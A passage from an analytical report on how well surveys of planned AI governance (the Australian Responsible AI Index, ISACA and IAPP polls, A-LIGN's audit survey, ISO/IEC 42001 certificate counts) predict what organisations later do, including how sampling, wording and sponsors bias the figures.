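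The expected gain is still modest, at less than half a percent a year. In the CFO Survey, executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone, more than executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect over three years. The two surveys cover different firms, but the gap suggests that executives find even the past effects of AI hard to estimate. *Firm Data on AI* also put the same questions to American workers, who disagree with executives about the direction of the effect on jobs and expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

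The American executives answered in November 2025, so their three-year forecast runs to November 2028. The best way to check it would be to repeat the survey with the same questions, although executives would be judging their own predictions and would have to guess how their firms would have done without AI. National productivity statistics would be more independent, but researchers could not use them to separate an effect this small from other changes over those three years.

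## Repeated surveys of planned AI governance

Businesses have recently predicted their use of AI fairly well, but plans for AI governance predicted adoption much less well in the Australian Responsible AI Index. The index surveys organisations on which governance practices they have and which they plan to introduce. In 2024, an average of 21% of organisations planned to introduce each practice on its list. A year later, the average share with each practice in place had hardly changed.

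### Thirty-eight practices, a year apart

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) surveyed 413 organisations online between 11 March and 22 April 2024. All had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. Fifth Quadrant, a research company, recruited people with influence over AI strategy from a business panel, and the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the work. The index reports how many organisations had implemented, planned to implement, or had no plans to implement each of 38 practices, such as having a governance committee or testing systems for bias.

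The index gives an organisation two points for each practice it has and one for each practice it plans to introduce in the next 12 months. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed a new sample of 418 organisations between 2 April and 5 May 2025, just after the 12 months covered by the earlier survey had ended. Its list of 45 practices included the original 38, a few of them slightly reworded.

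Fifth Quadrant doesn't calculate how many of the 2024 plans came true. The following calculation is not the company's own, but it uses only the percentages in the two published reports. For the 38 practices, the shares in place in 2024 add up to 1,196 and the shares planned add up to 799, which gives averages of 31.5% and 21.0%. In 2025 the shares in place add up to 1,214, an average of 31.9%. Therefore

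net yield = (1,214 − 1,196) / 799 = 18/799 ≈ 2%.

If every organisation had carried out its plans and kept the practices it already had, the average would have been at least 52.5%.

Between 2024 and 2025, 16 of the 38 practices became more common, 16 became less common and six stayed the same. The share of organisations planning a practice in 2024 did not predict how its use would change by 2025 (the correlation was 0.04).

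The index gives a planned practice half the credit of one already in place, so the average score of 43 out of 100 in 2025 implies that about a fifth of organisations were still planning to adopt the typical practice. Some of them may have postponed earlier plans, like the companies that replaced an old emissions target with a later one.

The average hides large differences between practices:

| Practice | In place, 2024 | Planned, 2024 | In place, 2025 | Net yield |
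|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to reduce bias | 28% | 25% | 39% | 44% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 18% | 33% | 39% |
| Monitoring outcomes for customers or employees | 25% | 22% | 32% | 32% |
| Best-practice guidelines | 31% | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| Checking vendors' performance claims | 18% | 13% | 21% | 23% |
| Impact assessments | 26% | 22% | 30% | 18% |
| Recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 25% | 30% | 0% |
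| Designated roles for responsible AI | 27% | 16% | 25% | −13% |
| Training for developers and deployers | 29% | 20% | 24% | −25% |

None of the 38 practices reached a net yield of 50%, so for every practice, assuming no change would have given a more accurate forecast than assuming that all the plans would be carried out. A negative net yield means that the practice became less common. Among a fixed set of organisations, developer training could become less common only if more of them dropped it than introduced it.

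Adoption of the seven rarest practices, each in place at no more than 25% of organisations in 2024, rose by an average of about three percentage points, while adoption of the eight most common, each in place at 37% or more, fell by two and a half. Uncommon practices may have been catching up, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. A practice is more likely to rank among the most common in a year when the sample happens to overstate it, and its figure will then tend to fall in the next survey.

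### Why the average hardly moved

Sampling error explains many of the individual changes. With about 415 organisations in each survey, chance can shift a single percentage by nearly five points either way, and the difference between two surveys by about six. Only bias tools, committees and outcome monitoring changed by more than that. Even if nothing had really changed, chance would produce about two changes that large among 38 practices, on average. Chance could easily explain the five-point fall in developer training, but probably not the 11-point rise in bias tools.

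The average across all 38 practices is more stable than the figure for any single practice. Based on how much the number of practices varied between organisations, the change in this average has a margin of error of roughly two and a half points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of two points to a rise of three, and even a three-point rise would mean a net yield of only 14%. This range assumes that both samples were random, but members of an online panel are not a random sample.

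The two samples also differed in ways that could have hidden some progress. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which score lower than large ones, rose from 18% of the 2024 sample to 23% of the 2025 sample. But giving the 2025 sample the same mix of sizes as the 2024 sample would raise its average score by only about 0.2 points. The respondents' jobs changed more, with general managers and divisional directors falling from 33% of respondents to 18%. These managers and technical staff may have different ideas of what their organisation does.

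A more promising explanation is that organisations new to AI joined the survey before setting up any governance. Among AI users, the share with less than four years' experience rose from 69% to 79%. In 2025 these newer users averaged 42 on the index, against 54 for the rest.

However, the changes that Fifth Quadrant reports imply that newer users scored slightly higher than experienced ones in 2024, 45 against 43. A larger share of newer users would have raised the overall average by 0.2 points at the 2024 scores, but lowered it by 1.2 points at the 2025 scores. Adding 1.2 points back to the share of practices in place would increase the net yield from 2% to about 8%, so newer users can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

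The 11-point jump among experienced users is harder to explain. Perhaps these organisations carried out their plans while the newer users slipped back. But the 2025 sample included only 75 experienced organisations, and such a large rise in one year suggests that the experienced organisations in the two samples were quite different.

Respondents may also have become stricter about what counts as having a practice. In September 2024, between the two surveys, the Australian government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which sets out ten "guardrails" for responsible use of AI. Among organisations using AI, the share reporting an organisation-wide AI strategy fell from 49% to 37%, while the share with a strategy for some divisions rose from 41% to 53%. Fifth Quadrant thinks organisations had learned what full integration requires and become more cautious about claiming it. That seems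 more likely than one organisation in eight cutting back its strategy in a year when AI use was spreading.

But respondents probably didn't become stricter in general, because their ratings of themselves on other questions didn't fall. Their average rating of their ability to build a responsible AI system stayed at 7.4 out of 10, and the share who said they had robust processes to prevent unfair treatment rose from 69% to 76%. Stricter standards may therefore have lowered some of the figures for practices, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large rise.

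The remaining possible explanation is that most organisations did not do what they had planned. Even a net yield of 50% would have raised the average share with a practice to 42%, ten points more than the survey found. To hide a rise of that size, the effects of the other explanations would have to be much larger than they appear to be, and all work in the same direction. It seems more likely that progress was slow, although the true net yield could well be 10% rather than 2%.

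Organisations may also fail to act because they lack money or understanding. In IAPP's spring 2024 survey, 64% of respondents said their AI governance budget was too small for their obligations and objectives, and 18% said it was sufficient. About half said their organisation did not understand AI well enough, and the same share said it did not understand its governance obligations.

### What a panel of the same organisations would show

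The net yield can be low even if many planners followed through, because organisations may also have dropped practices. If the organisations in the Australian survey had kept every practice they had in 2024 and adopted only those they had planned, the conversion rate would equal the net yield, about 2%. If they had dropped a tenth of their existing practices, it would be 17%. For half of the plans to have been carried out, organisations would have had to drop about a third of their existing practices, or more if there was any unplanned adoption.

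A drop of a third in one year is hard to believe for written guidelines, but easier to believe for training or monitoring, which stop when the person in charge leaves. Interviewing the same organisations twice would show whether the drop happened. It would also reduce sampling error, because differences between two sets of organisations would no longer affect the result.

Even a panel would not fully separate changes in what organisations do from changes in the standards they judge themselves by. An organisation that reported doing impact assessments in 2024 but only planning them in 2025 may have stopped doing them, or may have decided that its old assessments were not good enough to count. Asking for the date of the latest assessment in both years would help tell the two apart.

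### Confidence without the practice

In the 2024 survey, an average of 78% of organisations agreed with eight favourable statements about their AI systems, while an average of 29% had put a corresponding practice in place. Fifth Quadrant calls this 49-point difference a "say-do gap".

Some of the comparisons are rather unfair. For example, 82% agreed that their systems were human-centred, and 22% had assessed the risks and opportunities for human rights, but an organisation could honestly make that claim without having done the assessment. A better comparison is between the 73% who said they had a timely process for people to challenge AI outcomes and the 30% who had set up recourse for members of the public.

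The 2025 survey allows an even closer comparison because it added a question about formal processes for challenging decisions made by AI. Only 36% of organisations had one, although 80% now agreed that they had a timely process for such challenges. At least 44% therefore claimed to have a process but did not report a formal one. Some may handle complaints informally, but that may not help a customer who wants a decision reversed.

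Average agreement across all eight statements rose to 80% in 2025, while average adoption of the same eight practices was still 29%, so organisations became slightly more confident without doing more. This confidence could help explain why so few plans were carried out, since a manager who believes the organisation already handles complaints well has little reason to hurry with a plan for a formal process.

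In 2025, Fifth Quadrant also published a new comparison of organisations' confidence in meeting the voluntary standard's guardrails with their practices. The largest gap was in human oversight, where 58% were highly confident and 23% had specific oversight and control measures. But 37% had a mechanism that let people intervene in AI decisions, which is a closer match to the confidence question. Measured against that practice, the gap is 21 points instead of 35.

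Fifth Quadrant's 2026 follow-up, *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, used answers from nearly 250 organisations that had completed an online version of the index. Their average score was 44, close to the 43 of 2025, and Fifth Quadrant takes this as a sign that the result fairly represents the whole country. That is doubtful, because these organisations chose to assess themselves and their scores were much more spread out than in 2025, despite the similar average. The lowest group contained 31% of them, against 17% in 2025, and the highest group 21%, against 12%.

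The follow-up is more useful for comparing practices within one sample. Of these organisations, 45% had a governance committee and 17% had oversight measures suited to autonomous or self-learning systems. Another 25% planned to add such measures, but the earlier surveys are a reason to be sceptical of those plans. In 2024, 23% of organisations had such measures and 20% planned them, and a year later the share that had them was still 23%.

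In the 2025 survey, between 62% and 70% of organisations rated each of the ten guardrails as a high or very high priority for the next 12 months, about three times the average share that had planned a practice in 2024. These ratings are unlikely to predict adoption better than plans did, because plans led to little growth and calling something a priority commits an organisation to even less.

### Formal AI policies did spread

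ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, has found rapid growth in written AI policies. In its *AI Policies Are Low, Use Is High, and Adversaries Are Taking Advantage* (2023), 10% of respondents said that their organisation had a formal, comprehensive policy. The figure rose to 15% in *The AI Reality*, based on a March 2024 poll, then to 28% in ISACA (2025) and 38% in ISACA (2026).

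ISACA's polls also use a new sample each time, but the samples are much larger, with more than 3,000 people in each of the last three polls. ISACA gives a margin of error of two points for 2024, so sampling error cannot explain rises of 13 and 10 points. A change in who responds could still explain at least part of them. The 2023 figure is the least comparable because that poll was about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

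More organisations need a policy as more of their staff use AI, but this accounts for only part of the increase in formal policies. The share of respondents who said or believed that employees used AI rose from 70% in 2024 to 81% in 2025 and 90% in 2026. The share with a formal policy, divided by these figures, rose from 21% to 35% and then 42%.

The polls don't report how many organisations planned a policy, so the net yield can't be calculated exactly, but the 2023 poll allows a rough lower limit. In that poll, 10% had a formal policy and more than a quarter had neither a policy nor a plan for one, so at most 65% were planning one. The share with a formal policy rose by 28 points over the next three years, so the net yield was at least 43% (28/65), if the 2023 wording makes little difference. For the first year alone, when the share rose by five points, the lower limit is only 8%.

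This suggests that a survey taken after one year may be too early to judge a plan. The Australian practices could also begin to spread quickly in their second or third year. But a formal policy is one of the easiest governance practices to adopt, so its growth is weak evidence that harder ones will spread later.

Policies grew more slowly in the survey of business-transformation leaders that Bacudo reported, which was also repeated after a year. The share of organisations with an AI governance policy rose by three or seven points, depending on how one reads the published increase. In 2026, 27% neither had a policy nor ruled one out. If the same share had been planning one a year earlier, the net increase would equal between 11% and 26% of those plans. The share of organisations increasing their investment in AI-driven transformation rose by 46% over the same year, so spending plans grew much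 faster than policies.

### Staff needed and staff recruited

IAPP's surveys contain two statements about future staffing that look like plans, but neither is easy to check. In December 2023, IAPP (2023) announced that 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within 12 months. The figure combines organisations that already had one with those that only expected to. The survey the following spring used different questions. It found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, which would suggest the prediction was right, and that only 39% had a committee, which would suggest it was wrong. Neither figure is a fair test, because an organisation can work on governance without a dedicated function, and a committee may consist entirely of people with other jobs.

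In the spring 2024 survey, 98% of organisations expected to need more people for AI governance, but only 8% were recruiting. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people over the next 12 months. A few very large organisations raised this average by giving very large numbers, while 78% of respondents said they would need between one and ten. Ten of the 671 respondents said they would need nobody.

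IAPP calls these people "additional employees", but it also describes the 9.8 as the number that organisations would need "to task" with AI governance, so some respondents may have included people who were already doing the work. If so, part of the 98% reflects only nearly every organisation's need for at least one person to look after AI governance.

The recruitment figure also covers a different period. It counts organisations that were recruiting when they answered, while the 98% covers a whole year. If a typical search lasts three months, up to four times as many organisations, or 32%, could recruit during the year. That would narrow the gap considerably, but 32% is still far below 98%.

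An organisation's AI governance budget seems to be a better predictor of hiring than its stated need, because nearly every organisation gave the same answer about need. IAPP found that 38% of organisations with an AI governance budget above $5 million were recruiting for AI governance, compared with 6% of those with less than $100,000. Large budgets belong mainly to very large organisations, which recruit more people of every kind, so the budget may predict hiring without causing it.

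### Why a policy spreads faster than a role or a vendor check

An organisation can adopt a written policy with little more than a template and one approval. ISACA has offered a template for an acceptable-use policy in its online library since at least 2024. Once the policy is approved, the organisation can truthfully continue to say it has one, even if nobody does any further work.

Organisations can adopt an outside standard just as quickly. In spring 2025, about seven months after the Australian government published its voluntary standard, 33% of organisations told Fifth Quadrant that they had it in place. Only 25% had clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI, which come under the first of the standard's ten guardrails, so at least 8% must have claimed the standard without having the roles.

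An AI governance role requires a person with enough time and authority, and often a new salary. It can disappear when that person leaves or a manager reorganises the department. Training has to be repeated as staff and technology change. The retention rate matters as much as the conversion rate for these practices, because an organisation can carry out its plan one year and lose the practice the next. This may be why roles and developer training became less common in Australia even though many organisations had planned them.

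Some types of training spread quickly. In the ISACA polls, the share of organisations that train all their staff on AI rose from 6% in 2023 to 22% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, nearly as fast as formal policies. An organisation can buy one online course and assign it to everyone, but teaching developers to test a particular system for bias takes more preparation and a course suited to their work. Forecasters therefore need to know what kind of training a survey question covers to judge whether it is likely to spread as quickly as a policy.

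Checks on vendors are harder still, because an organisation has to repeat them for each product and depends on the vendor for much of the information. In 2025, 67% of Australian organisations used AI systems developed by other companies, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. A year earlier, 69% had neither made such checks nor planned any, the highest share for any of the 38 practices. The low share in 2025 is therefore mainly due to a lack of plans, whereas developer training declined even though many organisations had planned it.

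Thorough risk assessments may need tools that an organisation can't buy. Boston Consulting Group, one of IAPP's case studies, compared commercial products for managing AI risk, found none that met its needs and built its own. Its specialists in law, security, engineering and data protection now use the tool to assess projects at different stages. Few companies have the money or staff to do the same.

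Companies can also have AI policies without adequate controls. EY (2026) concluded from its survey of large US companies that controls were not keeping pace with the deployment of AI. Nearly all of these companies had a formal AI governance policy, but according to Neely, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 47% said they had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system. Some of these organisations may have had one, but the respondents worked in audit, security and governance, and would probably have to use it in an emergency.

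The Australian figures only partly support the explanation that easy practices, such as writing documents, spread more than difficult ones. Guidelines and committees spread while roles and developer training did not, which fits this explanation. But internal programmes to explain AI tools to employees fell from 41% to 36%, though they seem no harder to set up than a committee, and reviews of training data and algorithms for bias rose from 35% to 41%, though they require technical work. There is only one pair of surveys, and most of the changes are within sampling error, so the net yield of any single practice is not a reliable estimate for the next year.

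## Sponsors, samples and wording: why surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's survey showed 18% of US businesses using AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put the figure at 46.6% for December. Ramp sells company cards and expense software, and calculates its figure from what businesses spend. *Firm Data on AI*, which surveyed executives in four countries, found 69%. The researchers compared that result with the 88% the consultancy McKinsey found in a survey from the same period, according to AI News (2026).

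These figures differ by a factor of nearly five, but they don't measure the same thing:

| Estimate | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Official US business survey, December 2025 | 18% | Firms using AI, each firm counting once |
| US survey of workers, November 2025 | 41% | Workers using generative AI in their jobs |
| Spending records, December 2025 | 46.6% | Businesses paying for AI |
| Executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Firms using AI, with weights |
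| The American executives among them, November 2025 | 78% | Firms using AI, weighted by employment |
| McKinsey survey, same period | 88% | Organisations using AI |

A forecaster who takes current use from one row and later use from another can find rapid growth where there was none.

### Counting firms or counting workers

About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of the workforce, according to figures Allen compiled for the Federal Reserve. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms use AI counts every firm equally. The 78% figure from the survey of American executives weights firms by employment, so a firm with 10,000 employees counts as much as a thousand firms with ten. It means that 78% of workers have an employer that uses AI somewhere, though most of those workers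 may never use it themselves.

Allen thinks that firm size probably explains a considerable share of the gap between the 18% and the 78%. The Census Bureau's own data allow a rough check. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 32% of those with 100 to 249, the U.S. Census Bureau reports. Suppose the rate was 28% for firms with 50 to 99 employees and 17% for smaller ones. Weighting each group by its share of employment gives

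0.27 × 17% + 0.08 × 28% + 0.10 × 32% + 0.56 × 37% ≈ 31%.

Counting workers instead of firms therefore raises the Census figure by about 13 points, out of a 60-point gap. The true effect is probably larger, because the biggest firms in the top group employ the most people and may use AI more. But even if 60% of the workers in the top group worked for firms that used AI, the total would reach only about 44%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

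### Who answers, and who never gets the question

In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents to the Census survey didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of their firms used it, the Census figure for AI use would rise only to about 29%.

The four-country survey went to chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They should know what their firm has bought, but they may also feel pressure to say it uses AI. Allen suggests this pressure as a possible reason for high figures in surveys of company leaders. AI News reports that the researchers verified respondents by phone and did not pay them. This makes fake respondents unlikely, but executives interested in AI may still have been more willing to take part.

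Ramp's data don't depend on what respondents know or want to say, because they record businesses' payments to AI companies. However, companies that manage their spending with Ramp's software may be unusually willing to buy other software too, which would make the 46.6% too high as an estimate for all businesses. Ramp also acknowledges that it probably misses businesses that use Google's Gemini for free as part of their office software, which would make the estimate too low. We can't tell from the published figure which error is larger.

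Surveys of AI governance often leave out companies that don't use AI. Fifth Quadrant excluded them from the Australian index, along with organisations with fewer than 20 employees. In 2025, 33% of the remaining organisations had an AI governance committee. If 40% of all organisations of that size were using or introducing AI (an invented figure), and the others had no committee, only 13% of the total would have one. Both percentages would be correct for the group they describe, but a forecast that used one in place of the other would be off by 20 points.

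### What counts as using AI

Question wording can substantially change measured AI use. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking firms about AI use in producing goods or services to asking about use in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), and was 18% at the end of the year. AI use had been growing by about four points a year, so growth over a couple of months can explain less than one point of the jump.

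Ramp quotes the Census Bureau's explanation for changing the question. In interviews, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not think their business produced goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting.

Multiplying old figures by 1.7 to convert them into new ones would give badly wrong results for some industries. The figure for manufacturing rose by 159%, from about 5% to 12%, while the figure for professional services rose by 47%, from about 23% to 33%. Presumably many manufacturers used AI only in the office, which the old question excluded.

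The wording effect is much larger in the European Union's survey, which lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. The share that does is on average five times the share using AI in production. St. Louis Fed researchers applied this relationship to the US, where 10% of firms were using AI in production in October 2025. They predicted that about 45% would be using it for any purpose, but 17% reported using AI when asked the new US question.

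The researchers suspect that the list accounts for much of the difference. A manager who says the firm doesn't use "AI" may see "speech recognition" and remember that it transcribes its meetings automatically. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, barely changes the American figure. The Census Bureau also found higher use when it ran special supplements with longer lists of technologies and business functions.

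The four-country survey also distinguished types of AI, including text generation (41% of firms) and the creation of images or video (29%). If listing types of AI raises the American figure as much as the European comparison suggests, from 17% to 45%, the same ratio would raise the employment-weighted figure from 31% to about 82%. This estimate is crude, since the ratio may well be smaller for large firms, but it is close to the executives' 78%. Weighting and wording could therefore explain the whole gap between the two American surveys, even if executives did not exaggerate.

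Wording affects forecasts as well as current figures. In the last results under the old question, 10% of businesses used AI and 14% expected to within six months, which implied growth of 40%. Under the new question, the figures were 18% and 21%, which implied growth of 17%, although the expected rise in percentage points hardly changed. Applying the old survey's 40% growth to the new 18% would have produced a forecast of 25% by mid-2026, when actual use was about 21%.

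### How a sponsor can shape a result

Official agencies ask little about AI governance, so most figures on planned policies, audits and certificates come from companies that sell related products or services. The sponsor effect is how a survey's published result changes depending on who paid for it or published it, which can happen without anyone falsifying an answer.

A survey's sponsor can choose its sample. An audit firm naturally surveys people who deal with audits, and their companies are more likely than most to want another audit.

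A survey's sponsor can also choose the questions. More people will say they plan to "pursue" a certificate than will say they have a budget and a date for one. A seller also tends to ask about its own selling points. A-LIGN, for example, promotes the quality of its audits, and in its 2026 survey it asked respondents how important quality was and whether they would change auditors to get it.

Respondents who know who sponsored a survey may try to please the sponsor, or may think more about audits because an auditor is asking. Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of respondents that the survey comes from an audit firm and the other half that it comes from a university. Any difference in their answers would be due to the sponsor's name. The experiment would not capture the other causes of a sponsor effect, because both halves would come from the same sample and answer the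 same questions.

Finally, the sponsor can publish selectively, as political campaigns can with their private polls. Suppose a campaign commissions four honest polls of 1,000 voters each in a race that is exactly tied. Each result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best of the four will on average put the candidate at 51.6%. The campaign can release only that poll and announce a lead of just over three points. A company with a long questionnaire has even more freedom, because it can also choose which questions to mention.

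FF News' *AuditBoard Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Businesses Have Fully Implemented AI* gives an example of a seller publicising a low number. AuditBoard sells software for managing risk and compliance, and the number is the share of businesses with a fully implemented AI governance programme. A low number can help its sales because companies that have finished their programmes need less help. A seller gains when customers believe that everyone else is planning to act but few are ready, so its figures may be too high for plans and concern and too low for completed work.

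### What medical researchers have measured

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where published trials usually state who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies funded by others. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

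*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports in its abstract that manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed 0.83 times as often in industry-funded studies as in others. This is a reason to read a survey's table of answers before its press release.

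Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias using the usual checks of a study's methods. A manufacturer's trial can be well run and still compare the new drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, a sponsor can have an independent research firm survey a large sample and still pick a question that is bound to produce a high number.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. The first share is 1.15 times the second, and could have been at most 1.25 times as high. The paper reports the difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which can be misread as a threefold difference between the shares.

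These comparisons don't prove that sponsors' funding changed the results. A drug company may pay for trials of the products it already believes in, and those may be the ones that work. Similarly, the companies that answer an audit firm's survey may be more interested in audits than other companies are, and may have answered truthfully.

None of these numbers comes from a survey of AI governance, so using them to correct such a survey assumes that the effect is the same size in a very different kind of research. The effect could easily be larger in a vendor's survey, because a company surveying its market faces none of the constraints of a clinical trial, which has a control group, usually a written protocol, and data that regulators may examine.

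### The 76% that planned an AI audit

In A-LIGN's January 2025 survey, 76% of respondents planned to pursue an AI audit or certification within two years. The survey is a good test case because those two years are almost over. A-LIGN had an interest in the answer because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and many other audits.

The respondents were not typical businesses. A-LIGN reported that 92% of the organisations in its 2025 edition conducted at least two audits a year and 58% conducted at least four. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and few of those can need four audits a year. The 76% therefore describes companies that already buy audits. This is a reasonable group for A-LIGN to study, but a forecaster can't extend the result to companies in general.

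Respondents in a sample of this kind may also have interpreted the question broadly. Someone whose company undergoes a security audit every year can plan to add a few AI controls to the next one and truthfully answer yes. In A-LIGN's 2026 report for the UK and Ireland, 56% of respondents planned to pursue ISO/IEC 42001, 55% were looking at an AI certification from HITRUST (a US security-standards organisation), and 54% planned to add AI controls to existing assessments. These shares add up to 165%, so many companies must have chosen more than one option, and some will probably drop one because of the price.

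The main 2026 edition should have shown whether companies were making progress on their plans, but its announcement gave no new figure for planned AI audits and none for completed ones. Its figure on AI compliance can't be used to measure progress either, because it came from a different question than the previous year's. A-LIGN hired an outside research company to run the survey in August and September 2025. An independent interviewer may make respondents less tempted to please the sponsor, but doesn't affect what the sponsor asks or publishes.

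A-LIGN did repeat its question about audit quality, and the share of respondents who called quality extremely important rose from 70% to 80%. It could just as easily have repeated its question about planned AI audits, and adding one about completed audits would have made the survey far more useful to forecasters.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

The 76% can be checked against the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard follows the same template as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and it contains no test that an AI system must pass.

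An annex to ISO 42001 lists 38 controls. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that declares which controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the others, and the auditor works through that document. According to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), the certificate itself does not show which controls the company excluded. Two certified companies may therefore have committed to quite different controls.

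ISO writes the standard but does not certify companies. Private firms do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check whether those firms are competent. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that a certificate is usually valid for three years, with a follow-up audit each year. A company that achieves its planned certification can later lose it, so a forecaster has to choose whether to count all certificates ever issued or only those still valid.

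A certificate is evidence that the company has a documented process for finding and dealing with AI risks, and that an outsider has audited it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. CEPA, a Washington think tank, likewise says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. But CEPA thinks corporate customers value the certificate as evidence of an outside check, which gives companies a practical reason to carry out their plans.

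### How many certificates there are

ISO's worldwide count of certificates for 2024 left out ISO/IEC 42001, and outsiders can't easily count those certificates themselves. Tesseract Academy found that users of CertSearch, the international register, cannot list the certificates a given certifier has issued. It also found no mention of the standard in the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, nine months after BSI announced its UKAS accreditation to issue these certificates. Tesseract Academy sells checks of such claims, so it benefits from saying they are hard to verify, but anyone can repeat its searches.

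The remaining estimates come from companies with something to sell. NovelVista, a training company, puts the number of certified organisations in 2026 at about 350, which it describes as an industry estimate, not an official total. When the consultancy BCG (2026) announced its certificate in January 2026, it said it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to receive one. The two figures are compatible if certification grew quickly in the first half of the year, though it is unclear how BCG knew its place in the order.

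Of A-LIGN's roughly 1,000 respondents, about 760 planned an AI audit or certification. Even if all of the estimated 350 certified organisations in the world had been among them, fewer than half of the 760 would have been certified. All 760 could have been certified only if the true worldwide total were more than twice that estimate.

A more realistic comparison is with companies like the respondents. According to GlobalSTD, there were 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide in 2024. If 76% of the companies holding them had also obtained an AI certificate, there would be roughly 73,000 AI certificates. The estimate of 350 is about 0.5% of that. Counting each certificate as a company is imprecise, and 350 may be well below the real number, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

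Many of the 99% of A-LIGN's planners without the certificate may have added AI controls to an existing audit, which no register records. Others may still be preparing, and some may have had trouble finding an auditor. The first American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was only four months old when A-LIGN published the survey, and the standard that defines a competent certifier did not appear until July 2025. Still, a forecaster who read the 76% as the share of such companies that would hold the certificate would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Dividing the 76% by 1.27, the ratio from the medical studies, would have lowered the forecast only to 60%.

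### Why 36% of Australian organisations cannot be certified

In the 2025 Australian index, 36% of organisations, or about 150 of the 418 respondents, said that they had the ISO standard for AI management systems "in place". Most of the 150 cannot have had a certificate, because the survey took place in April and May 2025, at least eight months before BCG counted itself among the first 100 certified organisations in the world. Cybersecurity consultants would probably be among the first to seek a certificate, but BSI (2026) announced that Sekuro had become the first cybersecurity business in Australia to be certified only in April 2026, a year after the survey.

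The standard requires organisations to assign responsibility clearly, but only 25% of the sample had designated roles for responsible AI. At least 11% of the sample, or nearly a third of those claiming the standard, therefore had not met this requirement. Organisations in the lowest-scoring group had adopted an average of four or five of the 45 practices, yet a fifth of them said they had the standard.

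The respondents may have answered honestly. They were asked which "AI standards and/or guidelines" their organisation had in place, and the ISO standard was listed with Australia's AI ethics principles, which have no certificate. A manager whose team had bought the standard and used it as a guide could reasonably have ticked the box. Some respondents may have confused it with another ISO standard for which their organisation did hold a certificate.

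The Australian government paid for this survey and doesn't sell certification, but a forecast of certification based on its 36% would be about as wrong as one based on A-LIGN's figure. Readers therefore can't judge a survey's value for forecasting by its sponsor alone, without reading the question it asked.

### What sponsored surveys are still good for

Sponsored surveys can be useful because they cover topics that official surveys leave out, such as AI policies and planned audits. Vendors also survey new topics sooner. A-LIGN, for example, was asking about AI certification within about a year of the standard's publication. When no other information exists, even a biased survey can show which practices companies have heard of and which they find attractive.

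A stable bias leaves the size of a trend unchanged only if the bias is a fixed number of percentage points. If a survey always overstates the share of companies with an AI policy by 20 points, a reported rise from 50% to 60% still means a true rise of ten points. If the survey instead doubles the true share, the same reported rise means a true rise from 25% to 30%. The reported growth rate of 20% is still correct, but the rise in points is twice the true one. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of bias a survey has can trust the direction of the trend more than its size.

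Even careful surveys on related questions can show very different trends. In the year to September 2025, the share of US firms using AI in the Census survey rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. In the year to November, the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose by 9.7 points, or 31%. Worker use therefore rose more than twice as much in points but less than half as much in relative terms.

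The bias also has to stay the same from year to year, and with AI it may not. Allen suggests that when generative AI was new, companies worried about its security and may have been reluctant to admit using it, whereas leaders now face pressure to say they use it. If so, reported use has grown partly because companies have become more willing to report it. Answers about governance could shift in the same way after a scandal or a new law. High figures also have little room to rise. A-LIGN's 90% combines finished and unfinished policies, so it may not change when companies finish theirs.

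A sponsored survey series is most useful when the sponsor asks the same kind of sample exactly the same question each time and publishes the results whether or not they help its business. ISACA's figures on formal AI policies come fairly close to this, although ISACA sells AI training and credentials.

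## Outside audits of AI pledges and legal duties

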